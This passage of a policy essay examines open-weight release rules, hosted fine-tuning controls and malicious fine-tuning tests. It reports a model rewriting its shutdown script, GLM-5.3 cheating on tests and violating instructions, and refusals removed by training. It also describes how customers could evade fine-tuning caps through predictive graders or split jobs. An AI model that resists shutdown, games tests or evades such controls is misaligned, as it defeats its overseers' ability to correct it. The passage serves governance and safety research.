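DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has published one of the more detailed release rules. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe three tiers, based on how a new model compares with existing ones.

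| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, tests without service filters, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
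| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Analysis that documents a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), an overall benchmark ranking does not determine the tier. This matters because a model that trails the leaders on average may still lead in one dangerous field.

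The policy also separates approval for DeepSeek's hosted service from approval for publishing weights. The hosted service's filters do not come with a download, so DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without them. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, about a week before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. If a model at L3 fails to show a sufficient margin, DeepSeek can, according to Inc. Russia, delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular capabilities. It can still offer the model as a hosted service.

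These are real constraints on a company whose popularity rests on open weights. But testing without filters measures the capability of the weights as released, and the press accounts of the policy mention no further training before the test. For the invented model, the test would show a task horizon of 2 hours and miss the 10 hours it could reach with further training. The tiers might even favour a model trained under a limit. Such a model would probably look weak at autonomous work, so DeepSeek might rate it L1 for loss of control and publish it under the standard procedure, after which anyone could add the missing training.

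The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework comes closer to the reachable-capability rule. It asks developers to assess versions modified by a well-resourced outsider, which implies a large B. It also concludes that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower as-released capability than a closed model, which is the adjustment that dividing by u makes, but it does not specify how much lower.

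Capability is only one of the framework's four dimensions. The others are deployment environment (where and under what supervision people run the model), threat source (who or what might cause harm with it) and societal resilience (how well a society can withstand and recover from that harm). A model crosses the threshold when its capability, environment and threat sources together outpace resilience, so whether the same weights are acceptable might change from one year to the next, depending on whether hospitals and power companies have patched their software. This is a sensible description of risk, but it is difficult to use as a rule for release because the weights reach every society at once, including the least resilient. The framework does not resolve this problem.

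The framework sorts models into zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, provided the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the base model and for modified versions of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
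- **Red:** the developer suspends the release. If it discovers the danger only after publication, it can do no more than help others to limit the damage.

Z.AI had already followed something like the yellow procedure with its own GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings, Z.AI then widened access through its servers, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The procedure gives defenders time and can reveal problems before release. But it ended with the full weights in public, so it protects a training-objective limit only if one of the steps tests what outcome rewards would add and Z.AI is prepared to stop there.

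*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish weights, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. It gives Meta as an example of weak commitment, because in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. That framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help towards a catastrophic attack. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have reduced the danger by weakening the cyberattack abilities of advanced models they released, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The article also cites a count by the research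 firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### Misuse and agency

Most of these thresholds concern misuse, meaning how much a model would help someone attack a network or make a pathogen. Limits on training objectives instead target a model's own pursuit of distant goals. A model could be well under every misuse threshold and still be a good starting point for the kind of agent Cohen and colleagues want to forbid.

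The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework deliberately omits loss of control from its list of risks, although it is included in the red lines taken from an earlier framework. The framework says there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does, and that the risk will be added if such evidence appears. This position is reasonable for now because the leading closed developers also train for long horizons, so an outsider who adds long-horizon training to an open model mostly reproduces what closed companies already sell.

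The reasoning would change if developers adopted the limits. If the leading companies stopped using outcome rewards on long tasks, an open model trained under the same limit would give outsiders the means to build agents that the companies had decided not to build. Open release would then worsen the risk through a mechanism for which there is not yet evidence under the framework. A release rule based on today's evidence would have to change at the same time as the training rule.

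Other companies' frameworks also cover autonomy, though usually tentatively. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but listed long-range autonomy as a research area without a threshold. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included exploratory levels for models that can reason and conceal their behaviour well enough to undermine human control. Both companies keep their strongest models closed, so these levels mainly determine which safeguards they apply and how closely they guard the weights.

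DeepSeek lists loss of control among its four areas, including a model's ability to copy or improve itself without help. It also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. According to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but has no tendency to do so from one that also tends to deceive. This distinction is useful on DeepSeek's own servers, where the company controls any later training, but much less useful for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can change its tendencies.

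A threshold for agency would therefore probably not work if it measured a disposition, such as how often the model resists shutdown. The release rule takes the maximum over all affordable modifications, and for a disposition that maximum is probably easy to reach, because anyone can fine-tune a model on examples of resisting shutdown. Nearly every open model would then fail, including small ones that nobody considers dangerous, and the threshold would not separate safe releases from unsafe ones.

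The release test therefore has to measure ability and assume that somebody will give the model the worst disposition. For loss of control, the relevant abilities would include copying itself to other machines and continuing to run there, hiding its activity from monitors, obtaining money or computing power, and improving its own training. Task horizon is a convenient summary because it is a single number on a continuous scale, but it is crude. An agent that can work on a spreadsheet for 10 hours is not necessarily good at evading a security team, and the number also reflects much ordinary, useful work that nobody wants to restrict.

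Under such a test, a limit on training objectives counts only if it leaves the model less capable in ways that are hard to make up for, and giving the model a safer disposition is not enough. Developers will find this frustrating, because the model that behaves most safely on their own servers may score no better for release than a badly behaved one of equal ability.

A model's dispositions still matter for accidents, such as when a software company unknowingly removes the limit while improving its product. A developer could assess this risk by fine-tuning the model as such a company would and then checking how often it evades instructions or tampers with its tests, rather than by measuring the worst case. A limited model that stayed well behaved after this fine-tuning would be safer to release to ordinary users, even if a determined group could still make it dangerous.

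There is also a way to state what the limit itself contributes. Instead of fixing the budget and finding the highest capability, one can fix the capability and find the lowest budget that reaches it:

B*(M, T) = min { c(m) : C(m(M)) ≥ T }

Reachable capability at budget B stays below T exactly when B* is greater than B, so the two rules are equivalent. Suppose that $600,000 of training takes the invented model from a task horizon of 2 hours to the threshold of 8. Its twin, which the developer trained without the limit, already has a task horizon of 9 hours when its training ends, so its B* is zero. The limit therefore adds $600,000 to the cost of reaching the threshold after release. That would stop a hobbyist but hardly delay a large company. If testing showed that the figure was $50 million, the case for publishing the weights would be much stronger.

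### Counting compute over a model's whole lineage

Because reachable capability is hard to measure, some people would prefer a trigger that doesn't require testing the model. Regulators already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the American AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

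Compute thresholds can miss fine-tuning. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a downstream developer spends 10²⁴ more on outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning. If only the new run counts, it reaches a tenth of the European threshold. It was unclear whether the American executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, counted fine-tuning at all. A proposed fix would have counted it only above 15% of the original training compute, and the run in this example adds 1.25%.

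Lineage accounting closes the gap by adding the base model's compute to that of every run built on it. The downstream run in the example would then count as 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold, however small the added training was. David A. Dalrymple (davidad) drafted detailed rules for this in *Compute Thresholds*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page. He wrote them to prevent accidents during training, but they also suit released weights.

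Dalrymple proposes two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors would oversee the run in real time and could pause it. Above the "Horizon" threshold, the run would be forbidden by default unless both a supermajority of an expert board and all participating states approved it. Each run's total would include the compute behind its base models and any models that helped generate its training data, as well as the compute behind the models those were built from in turn. The rule would therefore also cover runs that copy a long-horizon agent's work by training on its records, because the agent's compute would be included.

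*Compute accounting technical details*, the appendix to the online essay Keep the Future Human, gives a similar definition. Its "compute causal graph" for an output includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, and doubtful cases are included. Taken literally, both definitions might count the compute of the world's largest models toward a small model trained on recent web pages, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Dalrymple proposes exempting data that provably existed before September 2021. That solves the problem in principle, but accounting for training on any newer text would be troublesome.

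Compute is also a loose guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that pretraining and reasoning training turn compute into capability at different rates, so adding them up mixes unlike quantities. The *Position* paper describes gains from scaffolding and from longer computation per answer, which may add nothing to the training count. Compute totals also don't distinguish training on process rewards from training on outcome rewards, which is a problem for limits on training objectives. Under lineage accounting, fine-tuning a large base model to translate Welsh would trigger the same scrutiny as training it to pursue profit for a year.

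Defenders of compute thresholds mostly answer that the thresholds are only a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes regulators using them to identify models of potential concern. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model would ruin small companies for little benefit. It also argues that other criteria for choosing which models to test, such as the number of users or the money spent, track performance even less well than compute does.

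Lineage accounting would work quite well as a filter for released weights. A rule could require a fresh assessment whenever somebody trains with outcome rewards over long horizons on a model whose lineage exceeds a set amount of compute. Counting compute across the lineage would cover small runs on powerful models, and the condition on reward type would exempt fine-tuning for tasks such as Welsh translation. Whether the developer could publish the result would then depend on its reachable capability. However, the rule relies on somebody reporting the run, and a person working privately on downloaded weights may not.

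### Arbitrary lines and moving lines

Critics say that thresholds are arbitrary, and they are right about the exact number. A model with a task horizon of 8 hours is hardly more dangerous than one with a horizon of 7 hours 50 minutes. This matters less if the response is graded, so that a model just below the threshold still gets a staged release and closer testing.

One could also derive the line less arbitrarily, from how likely and how severe a harm society will accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief on biological threats that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds and a better guide to risk than compute, but that they measure risk less directly than risk thresholds do. Converting capability to risk is especially uncertain for loss of control, because nobody has long experience of what agents with these capabilities do at large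 scale.

The larger problem in practice is that DeepSeek sets no numerical threshold. It says that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and it has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses for L3 models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, and it will include a statement of the evaluated risks with each release. An outsider would still struggle to tell whether the committee had applied the same standard to two models. An 8-hour threshold may be arbitrary, but others could check whether the company had kept to it.

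DeepSeek's tiers also move with the frontier. Suppose, on an invented scale of danger, that the strongest open model scores 40 and the leading closed model 60. A new model that scores 62 is L3, and DeepSeek must document a safety margin before publishing it. A year later, the leading closed model scores 90 and the strongest open model 65. The same model is now L1 and needs only the standard assessment. The red lines may not have moved, but in the reported scheme only L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis.

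The argument for setting thresholds relative to models already released is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a stronger one. This is a reasonable argument for any single release, but someone had to decide to release that stronger model. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases that each look acceptable, and it therefore asks developers to review their thresholds periodically. Relative thresholds are a particular problem for a limit on training objectives. If one open developer ignores the limit and publishes a strong long-horizon agent, that agent becomes the reference for everyone who uses relative thresholds, so the least cautious company in effect sets the standard for the others.

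Dalrymple's thresholds move too, but for different reasons. They rise a little every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause does not bring a sudden jump in capability. They fall when researchers discover how to get more capability from the same compute, after a rapid vote by a neutral international board of experts. Lowering thresholds this way suits released weights, because such discoveries also raise the capability that can be reached from them. A developer with a fixed capability threshold T could apply the same principle by raising its estimate of C* for the next model whenever a cheaper modification appears.

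## Can outsiders be given reinforcement fine-tuning within the limits?

A developer that withholds its weights can still let outsiders train the model by running the training on its own servers under its own rules. Customers get a model adapted to their work, and the developer keeps control of the step where rewards change the weights. How useful that control is depends on the design of the service. Some services take a short scoring program from the customer and do everything else themselves, while others run whatever training calculation the customer requests.

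### Access without the weights

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave its name to arrangements that let people use or modify a model through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Shevlane argued that the developer should restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering it or working out how it is built. He favoured cloud services over software on the user's own machine because users can alter software that runs locally.

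*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) places the options for releasing an AI system on a scale. At one end, only the developer uses the system. The next steps are gradual release to growing groups, hosted access through a website, access through an API (an interface that lets a customer's own programs call the model), downloadable weights, and a fully open system, with its data and code. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* includes another option, downloads for approved users only. Reinforcement fine-tuning is hard to place on this scale because customers reach it through an API but use it to change the weights.

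A cap on reward type or training horizon needs the developer to run the training, because whoever runs the training code chooses both settings. On its own servers, the developer can set the discount factor to 0 and give customers no way to change it. Once it has published the weights, it can only ask others to keep the same settings, for example through a licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences do much, and point to the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms expressly forbade.

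A developer could also refuse to offer fine-tuning at all, which would be simpler. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without a supervised alternative moves demand to places with weaker oversight, such as offshore providers and informal channels. He thinks subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep more of the activity auditable, although people determined to evade oversight would still leave. His evidence concerns chip smuggling and employees' use of forbidden chatbots rather than reinforcement learning, but the same logic probably holds for an ordinary company that wants a better agent and isn't trying to avoid rules.

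### How a fine-tuning service works

Suppose a hospital group wants a model to assign billing codes to doctors' notes. It uploads 500 notes as tasks and a grader that returns 1 for the correct code and 0 for a wrong one. The provider's computers run the model several times on each note and pass every attempt to the grader. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, then makes the better attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. If five of eight attempts at a note are correct, the average score is 0.625. Each correct attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and each wrong one gets −0.625. The optimiser applies that credit to every word of the attempt, including the reasoning before the answer.

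When training ends, the provider stores the new weights, often as an adapter, which is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the original weights. The provider gives the hospital group a private model to query.

This simple service uses outcome rewards, since the grader checks only the final code. Its training horizon is a single response, because nothing after the response can affect the score. It would break a limit on reward type but satisfy a limit on horizon if a whole response counts as one step. That definition is lenient, since a reasoning model may write many thousands of words before it answers.

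In May 2025, OpenAI began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to verified organisations. Customers could choose a grader that compared strings of text, ran a short Python program, or asked another model for a score, or they could combine these. The Python program ran in a sealed container with no network connection. Microsoft sold the same kind of training for OpenAI's models through Azure. In December 2025, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to its Bedrock service, beginning with its own Nova 2 Lite model. Amazon's customers could write the grader as a function running in Amazon's cloud or use a model as the judge.

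A provider gives up more control when training involves tools. In October 2025, OpenAI began a private trial in which models could call a customer's own tools during training. A single attempt at a task may then consist of many calls, each of which can act on a computer the provider doesn't run. The customer is then supplying the training environment, and the final score may depend on events long after the model's first action.

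Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, instead has customers write their own training program and run it on their own computers. The program calls a few basic operations on Tinker's servers: generate text from the model, calculate how the weights should change to make given text more or less likely, apply the change, and save the result. For reinforcement learning, the customer sends the text of an attempt with a number for each token, which sets how much credit that token gets. Customers can also download the adapter they train.

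The company running the servers can't enforce a cap on the horizon in such a service, because it receives only text and a column of numbers. It can't tell whether a credit of 0.4 came from a reviewer's opinion or from a sale three months later. It could look for patterns, such as the same credit on every token of a long episode, which would suggest that a final result had been spread over all the steps. But a customer could defeat that check by adding a little noise or by sending the steps in separate requests.

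Tinker's openness did little harm to any limit at its launch, because it trained models such as Qwen and Llama, whose weights were already public. It did make such training easier for people without their own hardware, and so let them get more out of an open model for a given budget. The same design would do more harm to limits if it were used for a closed model, because customers would have full control of the training objective even if they could not download anything.

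| Design | What the customer supplies | Who keeps the result | What the provider can cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted training with a simple grader | Tasks and a grader of a permitted kind | Provider | Reward timing and length of attempt |
| Hosted training with the customer's tools | Tasks, a grader and tools on outside servers | Provider | Number of tool calls, but not what each call does |
| Low-level training calls | Text and a credit for each token | Provider or customer | Almost nothing about the reward |
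| Open weights | Everything | Customer | Nothing |

Letting customers download an adapter matters less if the base model is closed, because the adapter does not run without the weights it modifies. If the base model is open, a customer who downloads the adapter has the whole tuned model and can train it further under any objective.

### Rules on the grader

A software company might want to train an agent to correspond with potential buyers for three months, rewarding it when a buyer signs a contract. This objective breaks limits on reward type and horizon. To keep to both limits, a provider could start by restricting the graders it accepts.

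The strictest list would allow only graders that run on the provider's servers, have no network connection, and receive nothing except the step being graded and what came before it. For work that calls for judgement, the customer would write its criteria in plain language and the provider's model would apply them. These limits would stop a grader from checking the company's sales records or waiting until the contract is signed. They would also stop it from calling another copy of the agent to finish the job, which is how the hack returned in the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues.

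A time limit is a weaker substitute. If a grader on the customer's server must answer within a minute, it cannot wait three months for a buyer, but it can simulate three months of trade in that minute and reward the agent for the simulated results.

A grader that predicts a distant outcome is a harder problem. The company could use records of 5,000 past deals to train a small model that predicts, from any single email, how likely the buyer is to sign. It could then submit this model as a grader that scores each email immediately. If the grader gives 0.30 to an email with an honest quotation and 0.45 to one that invents a deadline, training favours the invented deadline, although the training horizon is formally one step.

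Even with the discount factor set to 0, one-step training can aim at exactly the same behaviour as long-horizon training. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as well as possible. Long-horizon training looks for the action with the highest Q. If the grader returns Q(s, a) as the immediate score, one-step training looks for the same action. The provider's settings therefore can't show whether a score comes from a legitimate overseer or a smuggled outcome, because the difference lies in how the grader arrived at its estimate.

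For that reason, a provider should probably refuse scoring models that customers have trained themselves. If it accepts them, it matters a good deal whether the scoring model stays fixed. A model trained once on the emails of human salespeople can teach the agent their bad habits, and the agent may find inputs that fool it, but the results of the agent's own emails never affect its training. If the company retrains the scoring model every month on the agent's results, those results do affect the agent's training, a month late, and the service is in effect rewarding the agent for outcomes. A provider can tell that a customer has submitted a new scoring model, but it cannot tell from the file what the customer trained it on.

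A plain-language rubric is easier to check because staff can read it. The rubric "Prefer emails likely to lead to a sale" relies on the judge's foresight, which MONA permits. A judge following it might still approve of the invented deadline if it had no way to detect that the deadline was false.

### Rules on the length and credit of an episode

A cap on the number of steps in an episode limits the horizon. If an attempt ends after ten tool calls, no reward for the first call can depend on anything beyond the tenth, even when the reward is for the final result. A provider could therefore allow outcome rewards for short, checkable jobs, such as repairing a program in ten calls, and require process rewards for anything longer. That would keep much of what customers want from reinforcement fine-tuning.

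A limit on tool calls is easy to evade if the provider does not run the tools, because one call can start a program that works for a week or hand the job to another agent. So the provider would need a time limit and a list of permitted tools. It would also have to reset the environment after every episode. If files or messages survive, an action in one episode can raise the reward in the next, and a limit of ten calls per episode becomes a hundred calls over ten episodes. Cohen's sealed room deals with this by ending the episode before the door opens. A provider can run each episode on a virtual computer and wipe it afterward, but it has to trust customers to reset an environment on their own servers.

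For longer tasks, the provider could require a reward at each step. The grader would score each step and the provider would permanently record the score before the agent takes the next step, so later events in the episode could not change the score. The optimiser must also credit each step only with its own score. A service that summed the scores across steps would repeat the failure of ordinary training in MONA's experiments.

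With the scores on record, the provider can easily check graders hosted on a customer's server by sending the same step twice, once during the episode and once after it ends. A grader that doesn't use the final result returns the same score both times, apart from small variations if the grader is itself a language model. If the second score moves consistently towards the final result, the customer is letting the outcome affect the scores. The check would miss the sales predictor, which gives the same score at any time.

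### Rules on customers, records and finished models

The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification, access tiers and staged deployment among the controls its member companies use or study, mainly to guard against weapons and cyberattacks. Applied to training, verification would stop a banned customer from returning under another name and let the provider reserve longer episodes for organisations it has examined. It does little about the most likely violation, in which an honest company that would pass any identity check, like the software company in the example, breaks the limit while pursuing an ordinary commercial goal.

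Logs let a provider enforce other rules after the fact. A provider that keeps the tasks, graders, attempts and scores can compare jobs, and may notice that one customer has split a 200-step task into 200 one-step jobs. It can also trace a tuned model's misbehavior back to the reward that produced it. But the logs don't cover what happens outside the provider's systems, so a customer can still select for distant outcomes by running several permitted jobs, deploying each resulting model, and keeping the one that earns the most.

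This outside selection is much weaker than training, at least at first. Suppose each of ten variants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The customer keeps one, so the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most 10 in 10,000. In the terms of Bengio and colleagues' theorem, choosing among ten raises the share of dangerous models by a factor C of at most 10. If the customer then trains ten new variants from the one it kept and chooses again, the bound on C becomes 100. After four rounds it is 10,000, which guarantees nothing because the chance of keeping a dangerous variant could then be as high as 1. A provider could therefore allow a few successive jobs on one model and look more closely at customers who ask for more.

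Supervised fine-tuning needs rules too, because a customer can upload records of a long-horizon agent's work for the model to imitate. A provider can screen uploads for long sequences of tool calls, but may miss them if the customer cuts them into short excerpts.

Finally, the provider can test the tuned model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with automatic checks for several kinds of harmful behaviour. Because these tests measure the model's behaviour regardless of how the customer rewarded it, they can catch a problem that the rules on graders and episodes missed, provided that it shows up under test. The rules and tests together may still miss problems. Gomes and others cite research in which fine-tuning through commercial services weakened the safety training of hosted models.

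If the provider hosts the tuned model, it can withdraw it, retrain it, or limit how many calls a customer's software makes in pursuit of one goal. Call limits matter because a training cap does not prevent scaffolding. The provider can see the scaffolding's queries, though it will not always know what the software does with the answers. Customers can also collect the hosted model's answers and train an open model to imitate them. The provider's terms may prohibit this, but the second model's training does not run on the provider's servers.

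### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, to wider groups or through less restricted channels, and checks the results before each step. Z.AI recently released GLM-5.3 this way, first to security partners, then through hosted access, and then as public weights. It had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced on 14 August that it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It also conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after the weights were released.

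GLM-5.3 shows how much reinforcement learning can add to an otherwise unchanged model. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over the previous version, GLM-5.2, to post-training on the same base model. More specifically, the company credits more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. The release did not put a limit on horizon at risk, because GLM-5.3 was not trained under one. Its post-training concentrated on long tasks, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*.

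On Z.AI's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Z.AI reports in the model card that cyber ability grew faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. A model under a training-objective limit would be in roughly the same position as GLM-5.2, because anyone who held the weights and could pay for a similar programme could still obtain the gain. If the developer itself was surprised, outsiders who only queried the earlier version are unlikely to have predicted the result.

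The findings from each stage therefore depend on the access it gives. Security partners who send prompts can discover that a model finds flaws in widely used software, or that its refusals are easy to get around. Thousands of ordinary users on a hosted service may find uses that the safety team never imagined. Neither group will learn what outcome-rewarded training would add unless the developer lets some of them do that training.

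Stages also give defenders time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that when the company restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest models to find and exploit flaws. A developer can keep that requirement for as long as it wants. A two-week stage is short even for ordinary software repair, because the owner of a system must receive a fix, test it and install it.

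Outsiders went on learning about GLM-5.3 after the stages had ended. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, concluded in late September that its safeguards did little to limit misuse. At the end of October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in tests by the firm Irregular, the model succeeded at multi-step attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. Open weights have the benefit of making this kind of independent testing easier, but a hosted stage of several months could have produced many of the same findings while Z.AI could still change the model or keep it on its servers.

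The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 at one point showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Z.AI can correct its hosted service but not these copies. The page also listed 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones. There may be so few because a model with 753 billion weights is expensive to train further, though the page does not count versions that people kept private.

Z.AI did keep one legal control: according to IlSoftware.it, the licence requires a security review by Z.AI for certain companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount. This condition covers large hosting firms, which are identifiable and have something to lose, and it could be adapted to require them to refuse long-horizon fine-tuning. It would not cover a private group training on its own machines. Z.AI also released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence, which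 has no such condition.

A developer could arrange the stages around the limit a model was trained under. Selected partners would first use the model without training it. Customers would then get reinforcement fine-tuning with the caps on graders, episode length and credit, while the developer watched the logs for attempts to get around them. Next, a few vetted teams would train copies without the caps, in sealed environments on the developer's servers, to find out how far the model could be pushed and at what cost. The developer would delete those copies afterwards.

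Every one of these steps is reversible, so the developer could repeat the last one when a cheaper training method appeared. Publishing the weights would end the sequence and remove every cap at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to test again whenever the mode of release changes, and moving from capped fine-tuning to public weights is about as large a change as possible. If the uncapped copies turned out to be agents that the developer would not have built itself, it could keep selling capped fine-tuning and not publish the weights.

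## How should a model be tested again when fine-tuning is opened?

The developer has to estimate how capable outsiders could make the model, whether they get its weights or only a fine-tuning service. The only direct way to do this is to modify the model as outsiders would and test the result.

### Why a test of the released model gives a lower bound

A model's score at release is only a lower bound on what it could do after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may raise the score by removing refusals that hide an ability the model already has, or by adding a skill it lacks.

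Refusals alone can hide much of what a model is able to do. OpenAI has a set of long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, on which experts score roughly 20%. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained the model not to refuse and gave it more practice in biology, it scored above the experts.

Testing modified versions of a model raises the lower bound on its worst-case behaviour, because a successful attack proves that the model can reach a certain level. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds" on that behaviour, but this overstates what the tests show, since a different attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. A successful attack can therefore settle a decision to withhold the weights,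 while a decision to publish them also depends on how hard the testers searched.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study

The best-documented test of this kind dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

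They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect harmful training data, and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million to $10 million. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is of the same order as the adversary's budget.

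The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, running it on a nearly finished version of the model with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raised scores on these tests considerably. The training data came from public biology tests, OpenAI's internal collections and the browsing tasks behind its Deep Research product. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss-120b to spot them.

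For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to find a hidden string. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web. To stop it from looking up answers, they blocked websites that published solutions and any page containing the hidden string, and they saw no cheating. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

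The researchers mainly compared the tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before deployment. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with human experts where human scores were available.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for the tuned model |
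|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions that usually require laboratory experience or contacts | 80% by consensus | Below the consensus, within about a point of o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
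| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Hard hacking puzzles | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Attacks of many steps on a simulated network | None | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

The study and the model card, which used slightly different versions of gpt-oss-120b, differ on whether the tuned model or o3 did better on tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the tuned model stayed below o3 on average, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High in either field.

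Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing made little difference there. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor general skills as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, abandoned promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed.

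The researchers also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these techniques added more than 4 percentage points. To estimate the effect of repeated attempts, they fitted the formula

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

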